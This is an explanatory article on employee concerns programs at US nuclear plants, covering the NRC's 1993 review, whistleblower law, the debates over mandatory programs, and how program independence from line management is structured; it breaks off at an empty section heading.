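# Employee concerns programs at nuclear plants: how internal channels for safety concerns are built, used and judged

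## What an employee concerns program is and where it came from

An employee concerns program (ECP) is an office inside a nuclear company that receives and resolves workers' concerns outside line management, the chain of supervisors from a worker up to the head of the plant. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear safety, licenses companies to run reactors or handle nuclear material. The NRC encourages these licensees to have ECPs but does not require them, and the programs range from minimal arrangements to large, formal offices. Utilities built early versions in the 1980s at reactors still under construction. The NRC first examined the programs across the industry in 1993.

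### Four routes for one concern

A maintenance technician thinks something is wrong with a pump. *Reassessment of the NRC's Program for Protecting Allegers Against Retaliation* (NRC, 1994), the report of the 1993 review, uses this case to show how an ordinary disagreement can become bitter. The technician can take the problem to four places.

The obvious person for a technician to tell about a safety problem is the supervisor, who can often deal with it at once. Workers in the industry raise hundreds of concerns a day, and most go no further than a supervisor or a routine report. The supervisor knows who raised the concern, which does no harm as long as the two agree. But the supervisor may think the problem is minor or have a maintenance shutdown to finish on schedule, or the technician may have explained it badly. If the technician then goes to a higher manager, each begins to read motives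 into what the other does. The supervisor feels second-guessed, and the technician may see the next conflict as retaliation, even if the supervisor never learned about the conversation with the manager.

The technician can instead report the problem through the corrective action program, the plant's ordinary system for recording, ranking and fixing problems. The report goes to the department responsible for the pump and creates a record whether or not the supervisor agrees. The NRC's *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry to Raise Safety Concerns* (1996), the policy statement that followed the review, counts these reports among a plant's normal processes and mentions protecting identity only when it discusses the alternatives. A technician who files a report should therefore assume that the people handling it can see who wrote it.

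The ECP is one of those alternatives. Its staff take the concern, have someone look into it and tell the technician the result. Here the technician has some control over who learns their name. They can report confidentially, so that the staff know the name but withhold it from others, or anonymously, so that even the staff don't know it. If the report is anonymous, the staff may have no way to ask a follow-up question or send back an answer. A confidential report can still reveal who made it, because somebody has to go and inspect the pump, and if only two people ever work on it, their colleagues can guess. People who wrote to the NRC review team in 1993 thought that a good program warned workers of this risk at the start.

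Finally, the technician can go to the NRC, at any time, by speaking to an inspector stationed at the plant, writing, or calling a hotline. A concern about an NRC-regulated activity that has reached the agency, and that nobody has yet shown to be true or false, is an allegation. The NRC's brochure for workers, *Reporting Safety Concerns to the NRC*, describes what happens next:

1. An allegation coordinator contacts the worker to check that the agency has understood the concern, and normally sends an acknowledgment letter within 30 days.
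2. A board of NRC employees and managers judges how much the concern matters for safety and decides who should evaluate it.
3. The NRC evaluates the concern itself or asks the licensee for a written evaluation. Its policy is to ask the licensee whenever that is possible and appropriate, after considering any objection from the worker.
4. The worker gets a final report, and a letter on the status of the case if the work takes longer than six months.

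Because of the third step, a concern that a worker takes to the NRC can come back to the company, normally without the worker's name. Within the NRC, only staff who need the name learn it. The NRC may still have to disclose it outside the agency if an overriding safety issue requires it, if Congress, another agency or a court asks for it, if the NRC is pursuing wrongdoing, or if the worker has already gone public. A worker who wants more protection can ask for a signed confidentiality agreement, which the NRC does not grant routinely and can revoke. The NRC does not protect the identity of a worker who alleges retaliation, because investigators cannot easily examine how a company treated someone they may not name.

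The NRC prefers that workers raise concerns inside the company first, mainly for practical reasons. Its brochure says callers are usually asked whether they have already spoken to their supervisor and the ECP. In 1993 the agency oversaw more than 100 nuclear power plants and over 6,000 users of nuclear material, and could check only a small share of what they did. The licensee is also the one that can fix the problem. Still, some important concerns have reached the agency only because workers went to it directly. The NRC review team cited warnings about inattentive operators at the Peach Bottom plant, which the agency then ordered to shut down, and about bypassed safety interlocks at an irradiation facility in New Jersey.

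Two more terms describe the climate in which workers choose among these routes. The NRC's *Safety Conscious Work Environment* page uses that name for a workplace that encourages people to raise concerns, reviews, ranks and resolves those concerns promptly, and gives feedback to the person who spoke up. The NRC's policy statement adds that workers should feel free to raise concerns with both managers and the NRC. A chilling effect is a reluctance to raise concerns because of what happened, or seems to have happened, to someone who did. It can arise even when no one has retaliated. If a technician is transferred a week after an argument about a pump and nobody explains why, colleagues may conclude that the transfer was retaliation.

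### Whether the law protected an internal report

Protected activity is conduct, such as reporting a safety concern, for which the law forbids an employer to punish a worker. Most of that law is in Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which Congress passed in 1978 as Section 210. According to Congress's audit office (GAO 1997), the section makes it unlawful to discriminate against an employee for activities connected with reporting safety concerns. A worker who has suffered retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to give back the job and the lost pay. The NRC has had a parallel regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, since 1982. Under it, the agency can fine a licensee or change its license but cannot provide a remedy to the worker.

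As of 1993, the regulation protected workers who told their employer or the NRC about possible violations, refused to take part in an unlawful practice after pointing out that it was illegal, asked the NRC to act, or testified. It did not protect workers from discipline for other reasons, or those who deliberately caused a violation.

The reference to the employer in that list was added in 1992. Before then, the statute did not expressly mention reports made only within the company, and federal appeals courts disagreed about whether it protected them. Charles Atchison inspected construction work for the contractor Brown & Root at Comanche Peak, a Texas plant, and filed reports of defects without contacting the NRC. After he lost his job, the Secretary of Labor ruled that the reports were protected activity. In *Brown & Root, Inc. v. Donovan* (1984), the Fifth Circuit overturned that ruling,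 holding that the law protected only conduct that involved contact with a "competent organ of government."

Three days after the decision, Kansas Gas and Electric (1984), the owner of the Wolf Creek plant, sent the ruling to the NRC and renewed its request that the agency drop, or at least suspend, a fine in the case of James Wells, a quality inspector. Wells too had complained only to the company. A year later, in *Kansas Gas & Electric Company v. Brock* (1985), the Tenth Circuit sided with Wells and held that the law protected purely internal complaints. The company asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the Court declined in June 1986. White (1986), in *Kansas Gas and Elec. Co. v. Brock*, dissented from that refusal, joined by two other justices. The lower courts still disagreed, so a worker's protection depended on which court heard the case.

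The Fifth Circuit's ruling was a serious problem for the programs. The NRC wanted workers to raise concerns with their employers first, but under the ruling a worker who went only to the employer had no claim under Section 210. In February 1985 the NRC told the Labor and Justice Departments that the ruling would hinder its work on safety. The problem arose again in the case of Ronald Goldstein, who lost his job with the contractor Ebasco at the South Texas plant after raising concerns through SAFETEAM, the licensee's internal program. In April 1992 the Secretary of Labor found that Ebasco had discriminated against him.

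Congress settled the point in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, which renumbered Section 210 as Section 211 and added reports to the employer to the list of protected activities. The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* describes the change as ratifying what the Secretary and several appeals courts had already held. The amendment also gave workers 180 days to file a complaint instead of 30 and eased their burden of proof. But it applied only to complaints filed after it took effect, and Goldstein had filed his in 1986. So in February 1993 the Fifth Circuit applied its old rule and held that his reports to SAFETEAM were not protected.

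### The programs of the 1980s

SAFETEAM began at Fermi 2, a reactor that the utility Detroit Edison was building in Michigan. The company wanted to avoid last-minute allegations at its licensing hearings, according to *Speak up now, Detroit Edison tells nuclear project construction workers* in the trade journal *Electric Light and Power*. A utility near the end of construction had a lot to lose if a worker kept quiet about a defect for years and then reported it to the regulator. The program offered confidential interviews, and in its first year 20 percent of the workers used it to raise 1,300 concerns.

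The company traced 80 percent of these concerns to rumor and spent an average of nearly 20 hours checking each one. If that average holds for the rumors, checking them took about ten working years. Detroit Edison still judged the effort worthwhile because some of the other concerns, mostly about nuclear safety, were valid and led to corrections. These are the company's own judgments, and "rumor" is a convenient label for a complaint that an employer has dismissed. NRC investigators also reviewed the program, and Lieberman (1985) circulated their review within the agency that October in *OI Review of Fermi Safeteam Program*.

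Detroit Edison told the NRC in a later letter, *SAFETEAM Program*, that it had designed the program for a site full of temporary workers and was reconsidering it now that the plant was running. Construction workers leave when the job ends and take any unspoken concerns with them, whereas an operating plant keeps the same people for decades.

A larger effort began in 1985 at Watts Bar, a plant that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, was building in Tennessee. That August, TVA told the NRC that it had for many years encouraged employees to express concerns and that it considered this policy "extremely strong." It had nevertheless hired an outside firm, Quality Technology Corporation, to interview the workforce.

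The NRC's *Inspection of Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Employee Concerns Program* (1985) describes a plan to interview approximately 5,000 people, including TVA engineers who worked on the project from elsewhere. Workers could also call a hotline. The contractor kept a file on each concern, including details that could identify the person. TVA had no access to those files, and its nuclear safety staff received a version with the identifying details removed. Either the contractor or the safety staff investigated anything that might bear on safety, and the line organization then proposed a correction. The contractor and the safety staff could each send the proposal back. Once both were satisfied, the contractor told the worker the outcome. Claims of intimidation went to TVA's own lawyers instead.

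NRC inspectors visited in July 1985 and found the procedures and the program's independence generally adequate. They also saw a cost in the secrecy. A summary stripped of everything that might identify a worker could misstate the concern or hide how it related to the rest of the plant. (The contractor here ran the interviews itself. In third-party oversight, which the NRC later imposed at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, an outside firm with no other stake in the company supervises the licensee's own program.)

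TVA's *Employment* (1987), one of a long series of reports on the concerns, puts the total filed before February 1, 1986 at over 5,800. A permanent ECP in TVA's nuclear division took the ones that came later. The total can't be divided by the 5,000 workers to get a rate per worker, because the 5,000 was a planned figure and TVA's count covered its whole nuclear division. Not all the concerns were about safety. TVA accepted anything that an employee thought "unsafe, unjust, inefficient, or inappropriate," and 254 of the concerns dealt with employment matters such as layoffs, job grades and promotion. Seventy-three people complained that promotion among salaried staff was unfair. An office that invites every kind of grievance has to sort out the many that have nothing to do with a reactor.

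Another 775 concerns alleged intimidation, harassment or other wrongdoing. TVA's inspector general could investigate 389 of them, and found 72 percent of those either invalid or without supporting evidence. The inspector general was part of TVA and was examining claims against it, and some of the claims without supporting evidence may still have been true. In about a tenth of the cases, the person investigators contacted no longer had a problem to pursue, found that the written concern went further than intended, or was unaware of having raised it. This is at least consistent with the NRC's worry about summaries.

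The TVA report is more persuasive when it explains why people had kept quiet, because that account reflects badly on the company. In the early 1980s managers at Watts Bar, under pressure to improve compliance, decided to suspend or dismiss anyone who violated quality procedures, even workers who came forward with an honest mistake. Word spread that reporting a mistake brought punishment, and craft workers came to believe that raising any quality concern could get them fired. Employees could take concerns elsewhere in TVA, including to personnel officers and equal opportunity staff, but the inspector general found little evidence that they routinely did. The report does not find that there was an actual climate of intimidation, but it concludes that the widespread belief in one suppressed reports just as effectively, and that TVA failed to recognize it.

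### The 1993 review

When NRC inspectors asked in 1993, 63 of 72 power plant sites had an employee concerns program (ECP). The inspectors asked as part of a review that began after whistleblowers told the NRC's Inspector General that the government did too little to protect them. The Inspector General's office concluded that the agency's handling of retaliation claims did not give them adequate protection. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on this in July. That same month, the NRC's top staff official set up a team to decide whether the agency had done enough, within its powers, to enable workers to raise concerns without fear.

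The team wrote to about 300 people who had filed complaints or allegations, or had represented those who did. It held public meetings near four plants where discrimination complaints had arisen, and met with lawyers for both sides. These people had the strongest views. The team acknowledged that it had reached only a small fraction of the industry, and it could not tell how common retaliation was.

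The team found that "protected" meant retaliation was illegal, not that anyone would defend the worker. The NRC would not investigate every claim. The Labor Department would investigate, but if the employer contested the finding, the worker had to argue the case before a judge without the department's help. The team heard of people who had mortgaged their homes to continue their cases. After a judge recommended a decision, the Secretary of Labor took about 15 months on average to issue a final one, although the 1992 amendment allowed for earlier reinstatement. The team recognized that a notice describing all this accurately might discourage workers from using the process.

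The NRC team concluded that the existing system did not protect workers enough and was not designed to, and that the agency had not done enough within its own authority. The team's members were all NRC officials, which gives their criticism of the agency some weight. Among other remedies, they proposed a holding period, during which a worker who alleges retaliation keeps pay and benefits while someone examines the claim. They warned that even the full set of changes might not protect workers from retaliation. They thought the most effective improvements had to come from within the licensees and should include a "safety net" for concerns that workers would not take to line management.

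## Choosing a form, and the argument over making programs compulsory

The "safety net" that the 1993 review team wanted could take forms other than a separate office. In its 1996 policy statement, the NRC named four arrangements that licensees had used: an open-door policy, a policy of letting workers take concerns to the quality assurance group, an ombudsman, and an employee concerns program (ECP). A licensee can offer several of these, or none. The agency considered rules that would have given it more say over these arrangements in 1997 and again in 2002, but decided against them both times.

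### The four forms

An open-door policy lets a worker take a concern past the supervisor to a higher-level manager. It costs almost nothing, and the manager can often order a fix immediately. It may be enough at a firm with ten employees. Its weakness at a large plant is that the concern stays within line management. The manager who hears it relies on the supervisor every day and will probably ask the supervisor for their account.

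Quality assurance staff check that work meets the plant's technical requirements. Reactor licensees must already have a quality assurance program, and the people who run it know how to investigate a defect, so letting workers report concerns to them requires no new office. The arrangement helps less when the concern is about quality assurance itself. Atchison and Wells, whose cases divided the appeals courts in the 1980s, were both inspectors. The 1993 NRC team also worried that some licensees had limited their channels for concerns to "safety-related" matters, a narrow category in the NRC's rules. A guard who noticed a gap in site security might conclude that the channel didn't cover it.

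An ombudsman, who usually has no part in running the plant, hears complaints impartially and tries to get them settled. The NRC left this form out of the 1995 draft of its policy statement and added it to the final version without describing it. One ombudsman is cheaper than a staffed office, and workers can get to know the person they would be confiding in. But the program then depends on that person's reputation and on whether they can get independent technical help with concerns about equipment, such as a pump.

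A formal ECP has its own staff, procedures and files. People who wrote to the review team liked programs they could reach by telephone or outside working hours. They wanted staff who knew both nuclear power and interviewing, and who could get technical advice from someone other than line management. All of this costs money. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) describes such programs as useful for organizations large enough to support them, and accepts that informal practices may suit a licensee with few employees and a simple management structure. A very small firm would also struggle to keep a report confidential.

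The NRC's policy statement suggests that licensees weigh the complexity of their operations, the potential hazards and the history of allegations, as well as size. The review team thought that even a reactor site might not need a formal ECP if it had little history of harassment and a very good atmosphere for raising problems. Strong quality assurance and a defined route to senior managers might be enough. But managers have to judge their own atmosphere, and those at Watts Bar had failed to recognize how bad theirs was.

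### The 1993 census

NRC inspectors asked a set of mostly yes-or-no questions at 72 reactor sites and 12 fuel cycle facilities, which process nuclear material or make reactor fuel. They found an ECP at 88 percent of the reactor sites and 83 percent of the fuel facilities, or 73 of the 84 sites. The table gives the share of "yes" answers among those 73 sites. Only ten of them were fuel facilities, so each one accounts for ten percentage points in the last column.

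| Feature of the program | All 73 sites (%) | 63 reactor sites (%) | 10 fuel facilities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts anonymous reports | 99 | 100 | 90 |
| Tells the worker the outcome | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Accepts reports by telephone | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| Covers all contractors | 89 | 92 | 70 |
| Keeps reports confidential | 88 | 87 | 90 |
| Asks departing workers about safety concerns | 85 | 84 | 90 |
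| Follows a written procedure | 84 | 87 | 60 |
| Is independent of line management | 81 | 82 | 70 |
| Tracks trends in concerns | 42 | 46 | 20 |
| Has had an NRC inspection | 34 | 35 | 30 |
| Uses outside consultants | 33 | 35 | 20 |
| Publicizes the resolution of valid concerns | 30 | 25 | 60 |
| Rewards good ideas | 22 | 17 | 50 |

Almost every program accepted anonymous reports, and almost every one reported back to the worker if it knew who had raised the concern. But only a quarter of the programs at reactors publicized what they had done about concerns that turned out to be valid, although this is one of the few ways people who have never used a program can learn whether it works.

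A "yes" answer could describe very different arrangements. Some people told the review team about programs that were independent only in receiving concerns, which they then automatically passed to line management to investigate. Managers at such a site could still have described the program as independent. The definition of a program was also loose, and some sites that reported having no ECP answered "yes" to questions about its features. The team also had to use judgment to classify longer answers as "yes" or something else.

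The inspectors' questions also did not measure whether workers used or trusted the programs, and the NRC had inspected only about a third of them. Most of the employees who wrote to the review team had had a bad experience with a program or thought poorly of the programs in general. We can't judge from their letters how common that opinion was, but the letters do show that a program could have most of the features in the table and still put people off.

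### From the review to the policy statement

In 1993, only nine reactor sites and two fuel facilities lacked an ECP, so a rule that simply required every site to have one would have changed little. It was harder to say whether a rule could improve the existing programs.

Many people who wrote to the review team thought that if programs were necessary, a policy statement would be too weak to bring about change. But commenters also repeatedly pointed out that a mandate would achieve nothing where managers remained unsupportive. A few proposed going further and taking control of the programs away from the company. One proposal would have NRC staff take part directly in each program. Another would give each licensee an "independent safety advocate", licensed separately by the NRC and answerable to it.

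The team advised against making programs compulsory, chiefly because a program's success depended mostly on what employees thought of it. Even heavy spending on procedures, staff and publicity would achieve little if workers believed that management secretly opposed the program. The team doubted that the NRC could secure independence, credibility or management support through inspections and fines. It had also heard repeatedly that a uniform design could do harm, because the best programs were fitted to their sites. A plant with many short-term contractors and poor labor relations needs a different program from one with a settled workforce. Even at a site with known retaliation problems, the team urged caution about ordering particular features and thought the NRC should address the underlying management failures.

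It still concluded that every major licensee should have some safety net, and it asked the Commission, which heads the NRC, to say so in a policy statement. In February 1995, the NRC published a fairly firm draft for comment, which called it "important that licensees provide methods" for raising concerns outside the normal channels (NRC, 1995).

The NRC later summarized the objections without naming who had made them. Some commenters found the description of ECPs too prescriptive, or questioned whether the programs were needed or helped a plant's safety culture. Others complained that the passages on overseeing contractors imposed new requirements without following the legal procedure for making rules. Commenters also objected to the suggestion that senior managers get involved in retaliation cases. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, met the NRC twice about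 the draft and supplied its own revised text.

Commenters also warned that the draft would discourage workers from contacting the NRC at all. It stated that employees should normally bring a concern to the licensee before they went to the NRC, or at the same time. Going to the agency would not, except in limited situations, release them from a duty to inform their employer. Other commenters thought the NRC needed no policy statement if it would only use its existing powers to punish those who retaliated.

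In the final version, issued in May 1996, the NRC told licensees to "determine the need" for alternative channels and added that it was not requiring any. The draft had made feedback to workers a necessary element of a program, while the final version said it "may be" one. Senior managers had to make sure alleged retaliation was investigated but did not have to take part themselves. The industry got most of what it wanted on the programs. The change for workers was smaller, as the NRC deleted the sentence about their duty to inform the employer but still expected that they would normally do so.

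### The 1997 proposal

Nine months later, in February 1997, the NRC asked for comments on a tougher, standard approach. A review of the Millstone plant and a look at allegations across the industry had suggested that not every licensee was following the policy statement. The NRC included draft wording that it could turn into a regulation, a change to its enforcement policy or another policy statement.

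Under the draft, every licensee would have had to maintain a safety conscious work environment. The NRC would have watched for a list of warning signs. If its top staff official decided that a licensee had failed, the agency could have ordered that licensee to do one or more of the following:

- set up a formal ECP, if it did not have one
- commission an independent survey of whether workers felt free to raise concerns, with later surveys to check for change
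- establish an independent group to oversee its performance
- adopt a holding period for workers who alleged retaliation.

This mandate was conditional and would never have affected a licensee that performed well. The NRC also asked about an alternative that would have applied to all licensees, but it consisted of holding periods and regular surveys. The agency never proposed requiring every licensee to have an ECP.

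The commission received 31 comments, which Callan (1997), the head of the NRC's staff, listed for the commissioners in *Resolution of Public Comments in Response to Request for Public Comments*. Almost all the commenters thought the existing rules were enough, but the list is not a sample of opinion in the industry's workforce. Eighteen comments came from companies that ran reactors. Six came from two reactor vendors, a company that used nuclear material, a law firm for utilities, and NEI, which is listed twice. One came from a union.

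NEI argued that the NRC already had the power it needed, citing Millstone, where the agency had fined the owner seven times and ordered it to bring in an independent overseer without any new rule. It thought inspectors could not consistently judge whether a workplace was "safety-conscious", because that meant judging employees' state of mind. NEI said complaint counts could mislead them by rising after legitimate layoffs, for example, and that using the counts against a company would penalize plants where people freely went to the NRC. It also argued that an order to keep paying a worker would be a personal remedy, which Congress had left to the Department of Labor. It thought managers who knew the plant should make the decisions about programs and surveys.

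These were partly arguments for leaving the industry alone. NEI was less reluctant to see obligations placed on workers. If the NRC took further action, NEI wanted it to make "unequivocal" an employee's duty to tell the licensee about a safety concern before telling the NRC, or at the same time. That would have strengthened the expectation that had drawn complaints in 1995.

Opposition from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticized the nuclear industry, is harder to attribute to self-interest. Its engineer David Lochbaum wrote that the well-known failures had happened because a few licensees broke the existing rules and the NRC did not respond to clear signals. One company had received six-figure fines for harassment and intimidation in three of the four years before the NRC put its plants on a watch list. Lochbaum saw no reason to think another rule would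 help if the agency hadn't acted on that record. He wanted the NRC to commit to its own programs.

Lochbaum also defended letting licensees use different programs. According to the letter, which Callan attached for the commissioners, some licensees had a formal employee concerns program, while others relied on line management and let workers take concerns further, to senior managers or quality assurance. Lochbaum doubted that two licensees with healthy workplaces could swap programs without causing trouble at both. A standard program could also make a bad plant look as if it had reformed. Even the worst offender can put up posters, but workers won't trust an open-door policy if colleagues who raise concerns lose their jobs.

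UCS wanted stricter enforcement, and better use of it. The NRC had recently barred a senior manager from nuclear work for five years for helping to intimidate an employee who had raised a concern, and had announced this in a press release. Lochbaum suggested issuing an Information Notice, because licensees train their staff on the notices the NRC sends out about problems at other plants, but not on press releases. The NRC staff agreed to make better use of the notices. The letter also urged the NRC to ask why people who brought it allegations had bypassed their company's own channels.

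Local 97 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers supported the proposal because it thought the existing rules were inadequate. The state of Illinois preferred informal guidance. A consulting firm, Cheney & Associates, expected the government and the companies to disregard the scheme as they had earlier ones, and proposed criminal penalties for anyone who failed to report a problem they had identified.

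In November 1997 Callan recommended withdrawing the proposal. The staff had come to agree that the NRC needed room to treat each case separately and that its powers were sufficient. The NRC's *Resolution of Public Comments in the Federal Register Notice* (1998) records that all four commissioners approved. Only Commissioner Diaz objected to the staff's plan to keep looking for warning signs, because he thought the agency had more urgent work. The NRC then published *Safety-Conscious Work Environment; Withdrawal of Proposal* (1998), which repeated that the agency could still issue orders and fines when discrimination occurred and that a licensee could adopt a holding period voluntarily.

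### Can a rule do any good if managers are hostile?

The review team, NEI and UCS all relied on some form of the claim that the NRC cannot order managers to support a program. This is surely true, but it does not settle whether a rule would be useful, because the same could be said of much that the NRC does require. Quality assurance, for example, works badly under managers who resent it, but the NRC still requires and inspects it.

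A rule could easily have required some of the features that inspectors asked about in 1993. About five of the 63 reactor programs did not cover all contractors, even though the review team had found that many retaliation complaints came from contractors' employees. A rule could have required this coverage, and an inspector could have checked it in an afternoon. About eleven programs did not report being independent of line management. Independence is harder to require, since a company can change its organization chart and leave the same people in control, but a rule could still have specified who may investigate a concern.

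A stronger objection to a mandate than that it would be useless is that it could expose workers who raise concerns. Some people who wrote to the review team believed that the only purpose of an ECP was to tell management who was complaining. If managers at a plant do want to know that, a compulsory program gives them a new way to find out, and the NRC's order makes the program look trustworthy. This problem would have been acute under the 1997 proposal, which would have imposed programs on the licensees that had already lost their workers' confidence. But if those licensees are left to choose, the managers least willing to hear bad news decide whether to have a program through which others might hear it.

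None of these parties had evidence comparing how compulsory and voluntary programs perform. They argued from experience of individual plants, and the NRC made its decision on that basis. That experience gives good grounds for rejecting a detailed, uniform design, but much weaker grounds for rejecting a modest rule requiring larger licensees to offer a confidential channel outside line management, open it to contractors and report back to the people who used it. The NRC never asked for comments on such a rule. It asked about a package that combined an order to set up an ECP with holding periods, outside oversight and a general judgment on the state of the workplace, and most of the objections were to those other parts.

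### Guidance in place of a rule

The idea came back in 2002, when a group of senior NRC managers recommended a regulation for overseeing the safety conscious work environment. In *Gimme Three Steps*, a set of slides for the NRC, Lochbaum (2002) complained that the group had developed the idea out of public view and that nobody yet had the "clearly defined attributes" such a rule would need. UCS had opposed the rule in 1997 and still did, and Lochbaum predicted it would probably oppose it again in 2007.

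The Commission rejected the recommendation in March 2003 and called for guidance on good practices instead (Vietti-Cook, 2003, *Staff Requirements*). In the same decision, it generally agreed that NRC investigators could concentrate on the more serious discrimination complaints and refer the others to the licensee if the worker consented. But it thought this might be appropriate only where the licensee had a suitable ECP. Companies that preferred to examine such complaints themselves would therefore have a reason to set up an ECP, without the NRC having to prescribe its design. The drawback is that some workers' complaints of retaliation would go back to the employer they were complaining about.

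The commissioners also asked the staff to follow foreign regulators' efforts to measure and regulate safety culture, a plant's overall attention to safety. They were particularly interested in objective measures, because subjectivity was the main objection to regulating safety culture directly.

Even guidance met resistance. The NRC's *Proposed Generic Communication; Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2004) responded to comments on the agency's outline of the guidance. Industry representatives wanted to write the guidance themselves and pointed out that NEI already had a manual for ECPs. They feared that any NRC guidance would become a requirement in practice. Another comment warned that the phrase "best practices" might lead readers to think that someone had objectively shown the practices to work, when nobody had. The NRC removed the phrase from the title.

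The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the government's own nuclear sites, also decided against a rule. Hanford Challenge, a group that campaigns for a safe cleanup of the Hanford site in Washington State, had asked the department in August 2009 to adopt a version of the NRC's approach as a regulation. Safety+Health's *DOE denies petition to establish ‘safety-conscious’ rule* reports that the department called this unnecessary given existing protections for workers.

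The NRC issued its own guidance in August 2005 as Regulatory Issue Summary 2005-18, a type of document that informs licensees but does not bind them. The NRC expects every licensee and contractor, whatever its size, to maintain a safety conscious work environment, but no regulation requires this, and the guidance does not require anyone to have an employee concerns program. The agency offers a sample of practices that have been effective in some situations and warns that following them may not improve a workplace unless the site's managers do more. It also told licensees that inspectors would not use the guidance to expand their assessments.

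## Making the program independent of line management

The NRC's 2005 guidance suggests a process outside line management but leaves licensees to decide how separate it should be. The NRC reported that most of the people who raised the subject with the 1993 review team thought independence was critical to a program's credibility. They wanted the program to report to a high-level corporate official, and their confidence fell sharply when they thought line management influenced or controlled the program's staff.

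In that year's census, NRC inspectors recorded most programs as independent of line management. But independence depends on who chooses the program's head, pays for the staff, ranks, investigates and closes concerns, can open the files, and checks the program's own work. A company can give the program control over some of these matters and keep control of the rest.

The industry's guide to ECPs, NEI 97-05, leaves the design of a program to licensees. In *Best Practices to Establish and Maintain a Safety-Conscious Work Environment*, Dugger (2004) described the guide on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute as a "tool box" and stressed that the institute did not mean to dictate the shape of a whole program. The guide contains sample policies, job descriptions for program staff, and suggestions on confidentiality, self-assessment and the use of third-party investigators, all of which licensees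 can copy or adapt.

### Whom the program answers to

A program's head can report to the plant manager, to an executive over all the company's reactors, or to someone outside the nuclear business, such as the chief executive or a committee of the board. The plant manager can get a pump inspected the same afternoon, but has to keep the plant on schedule and may be the subject of the concern. An executive over several plants faces less daily pressure but is still responsible for their output. A board member has less reason to protect a particular manager, but has less time for the program and may consider it only once a quarter.

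TVA, the owner of Watts Bar, chose the middle option. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Work Environment for Nuclear Oversight* (2016) describes an ECP in the same group as quality assurance, called Nuclear Oversight. Each of the three plants had one ECP employee. The program's senior manager reported directly to the group's vice president, not through the plant managers. This arrangement is close to what people had asked for in 1993.

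In May and June 2016 the inspector general's staff interviewed the four ECP employees who worked under that manager. Three did not feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Two had this fear even about raising nuclear safety concerns, although all four said they would still report a safety problem. Two thought someone had influenced their work, and one had felt pressure to change a report. These are the perceptions of only four people, but they were almost the whole program, and their job was to help colleagues who feared retaliation.

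TVA responded with monthly visits by managers, training, independent assessments and a refocused employee advisory group, but did not change the program's place in the organization. Interviewers returned in early 2018 for the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Nuclear Oversight Work Environment Follow-Up* (2018). Three of the four ECP employees still did not feel free to raise every kind of concern, though only one now felt that way about raising nuclear safety concerns. Most of them also trusted their manager less than before. A new reporting line would not have repaired the strained relations within the five-person team.

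Paragon, a nuclear supplier, runs its ECP through a committee of executives that includes the chief executive, the chief operating officer and the vice president for human resources. The vice president for quality assurance administers the program. The executives can order almost any fix, but they are also the company's most senior line managers. A worker who thinks the company shipped a part too soon would be complaining to people with authority over shipping.

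Another company's web page, *Nuclear Employee Concerns Program*, describes a single office that runs the ECP and oversees safety culture. Its staff can connect one worker's complaint with a wider pattern, but when they assess whether people feel free to speak up, they are partly assessing their own work.

TVA's arrangement kept the program furthest from the people whose decisions workers were likely to question. But half the program's staff thought someone had influenced their work, so a program's place on the organization chart is weak evidence of its independence.

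### Who pays for the staff, and where they go next

If the plant funds the program from its operating budget, a manager can weaken it by cutting its funds, without interfering in any case. A corporate budget avoids this, but it may not pay for much. One person per site has to handle concerns about welding, wiring, radiation and harassment, and will often have to borrow expertise from the department that the concern is about. People who wrote to the 1993 review team wanted programs to have dedicated resources. Giving the program's head money to hire independent experts without asking permission would probably make the program more independent than having the head report to a more senior executive.

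They also complained about program staff who stayed close to line managers. This is hard to avoid at a plant where everyone has worked together for years, and it gets worse if the staff expect to return to their old departments. TVA had this problem in quality assurance, where the managers at two of its three plants had rotated in from plant jobs. Several people told the inspector general's staff that someone in such a post might play down a concern for fear of retaliation after returning to the plant.

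TVA's managers defended rotation as an industry best practice and a chance to learn, and an ECP investigator who has run a control room does have an advantage. One employee described a remedy from an earlier job, where people who finished a rotation joined a different group instead of returning to their old one. An ECP that borrows staff from the plant could adopt the same rule.

### Ranking, investigating and closing

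Where programs were independent only in receiving concerns, line management still controlled how those concerns were handled. Suppose a technician tells the ECP about a faulty pump, and the ECP automatically sends the concern to the maintenance department. The maintenance manager decides how urgent it is, picks an engineer to look at it and writes the answer, which the ECP passes on. The technician has avoided a conversation with the supervisor, but the same department has still judged the concern, and its manager now knows that someone went around the department.

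Commenters in 1993 particularly disliked programs that let line management decide which concerns to follow up first. A low ranking can amount to a refusal, because a concern behind a year's backlog may never get an answer. But if the ECP does the ranking, its staff may miss something urgent if they lack the right technical knowledge. Under the NRC guidance, concerns brought to an alternative program need the same reviews as any others, to decide whether the equipment can still do its job and whether the licensee must report the problem. The ECP will usually need the plant's engineers for these reviews, but it can keep the power to rank a concern higher than they suggest.

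When a concern is about a pump, the department responsible for the pump knows it best and will have to repair it, so a program can't keep line management out completely. It can require the investigator to come from another department, another plant or an outside firm. But a colleague from another department may soon need a favor from the one being investigated, and an outsider may take weeks to learn how the plant works.

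TVA redesigned its program in 2019. According to *Review of TVA Employee Concerns Program 2.206 Petition* (Lochbaum, 2020), the new process brought management into concerns that did not involve retaliation, harassment or a chilled work environment, the NRC's term for a chilling effect that has spread through a group of workers. Lochbaum, an adviser to people who had petitioned the NRC about the redesign, asked whether the new process was only "a longer pathway to management."

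For a plain equipment problem, a longer pathway may be enough, provided the ECP can reject a poor answer. But when NRC inspectors asked workers at TVA's Sequoyah plant about the proposed structure, 31 percent worried that it would not be independent of management. Most were still willing to use the program.

The power to reject a department's answer depends on who can close the case. If the department can, it may close the case by promising a repair that it later postpones. The ECP can hold the case open until it has seen the repair, but its staff may then come under pressure to sign off. Giving the worker a veto would leave some cases open forever. The 1985 program at Watts Bar made managers satisfy two separate groups before a case could close. The NRC's guidance also suggests an appeal process, which is worth having only if appeals go to someone who did not make the original decision.

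### Who sees the files

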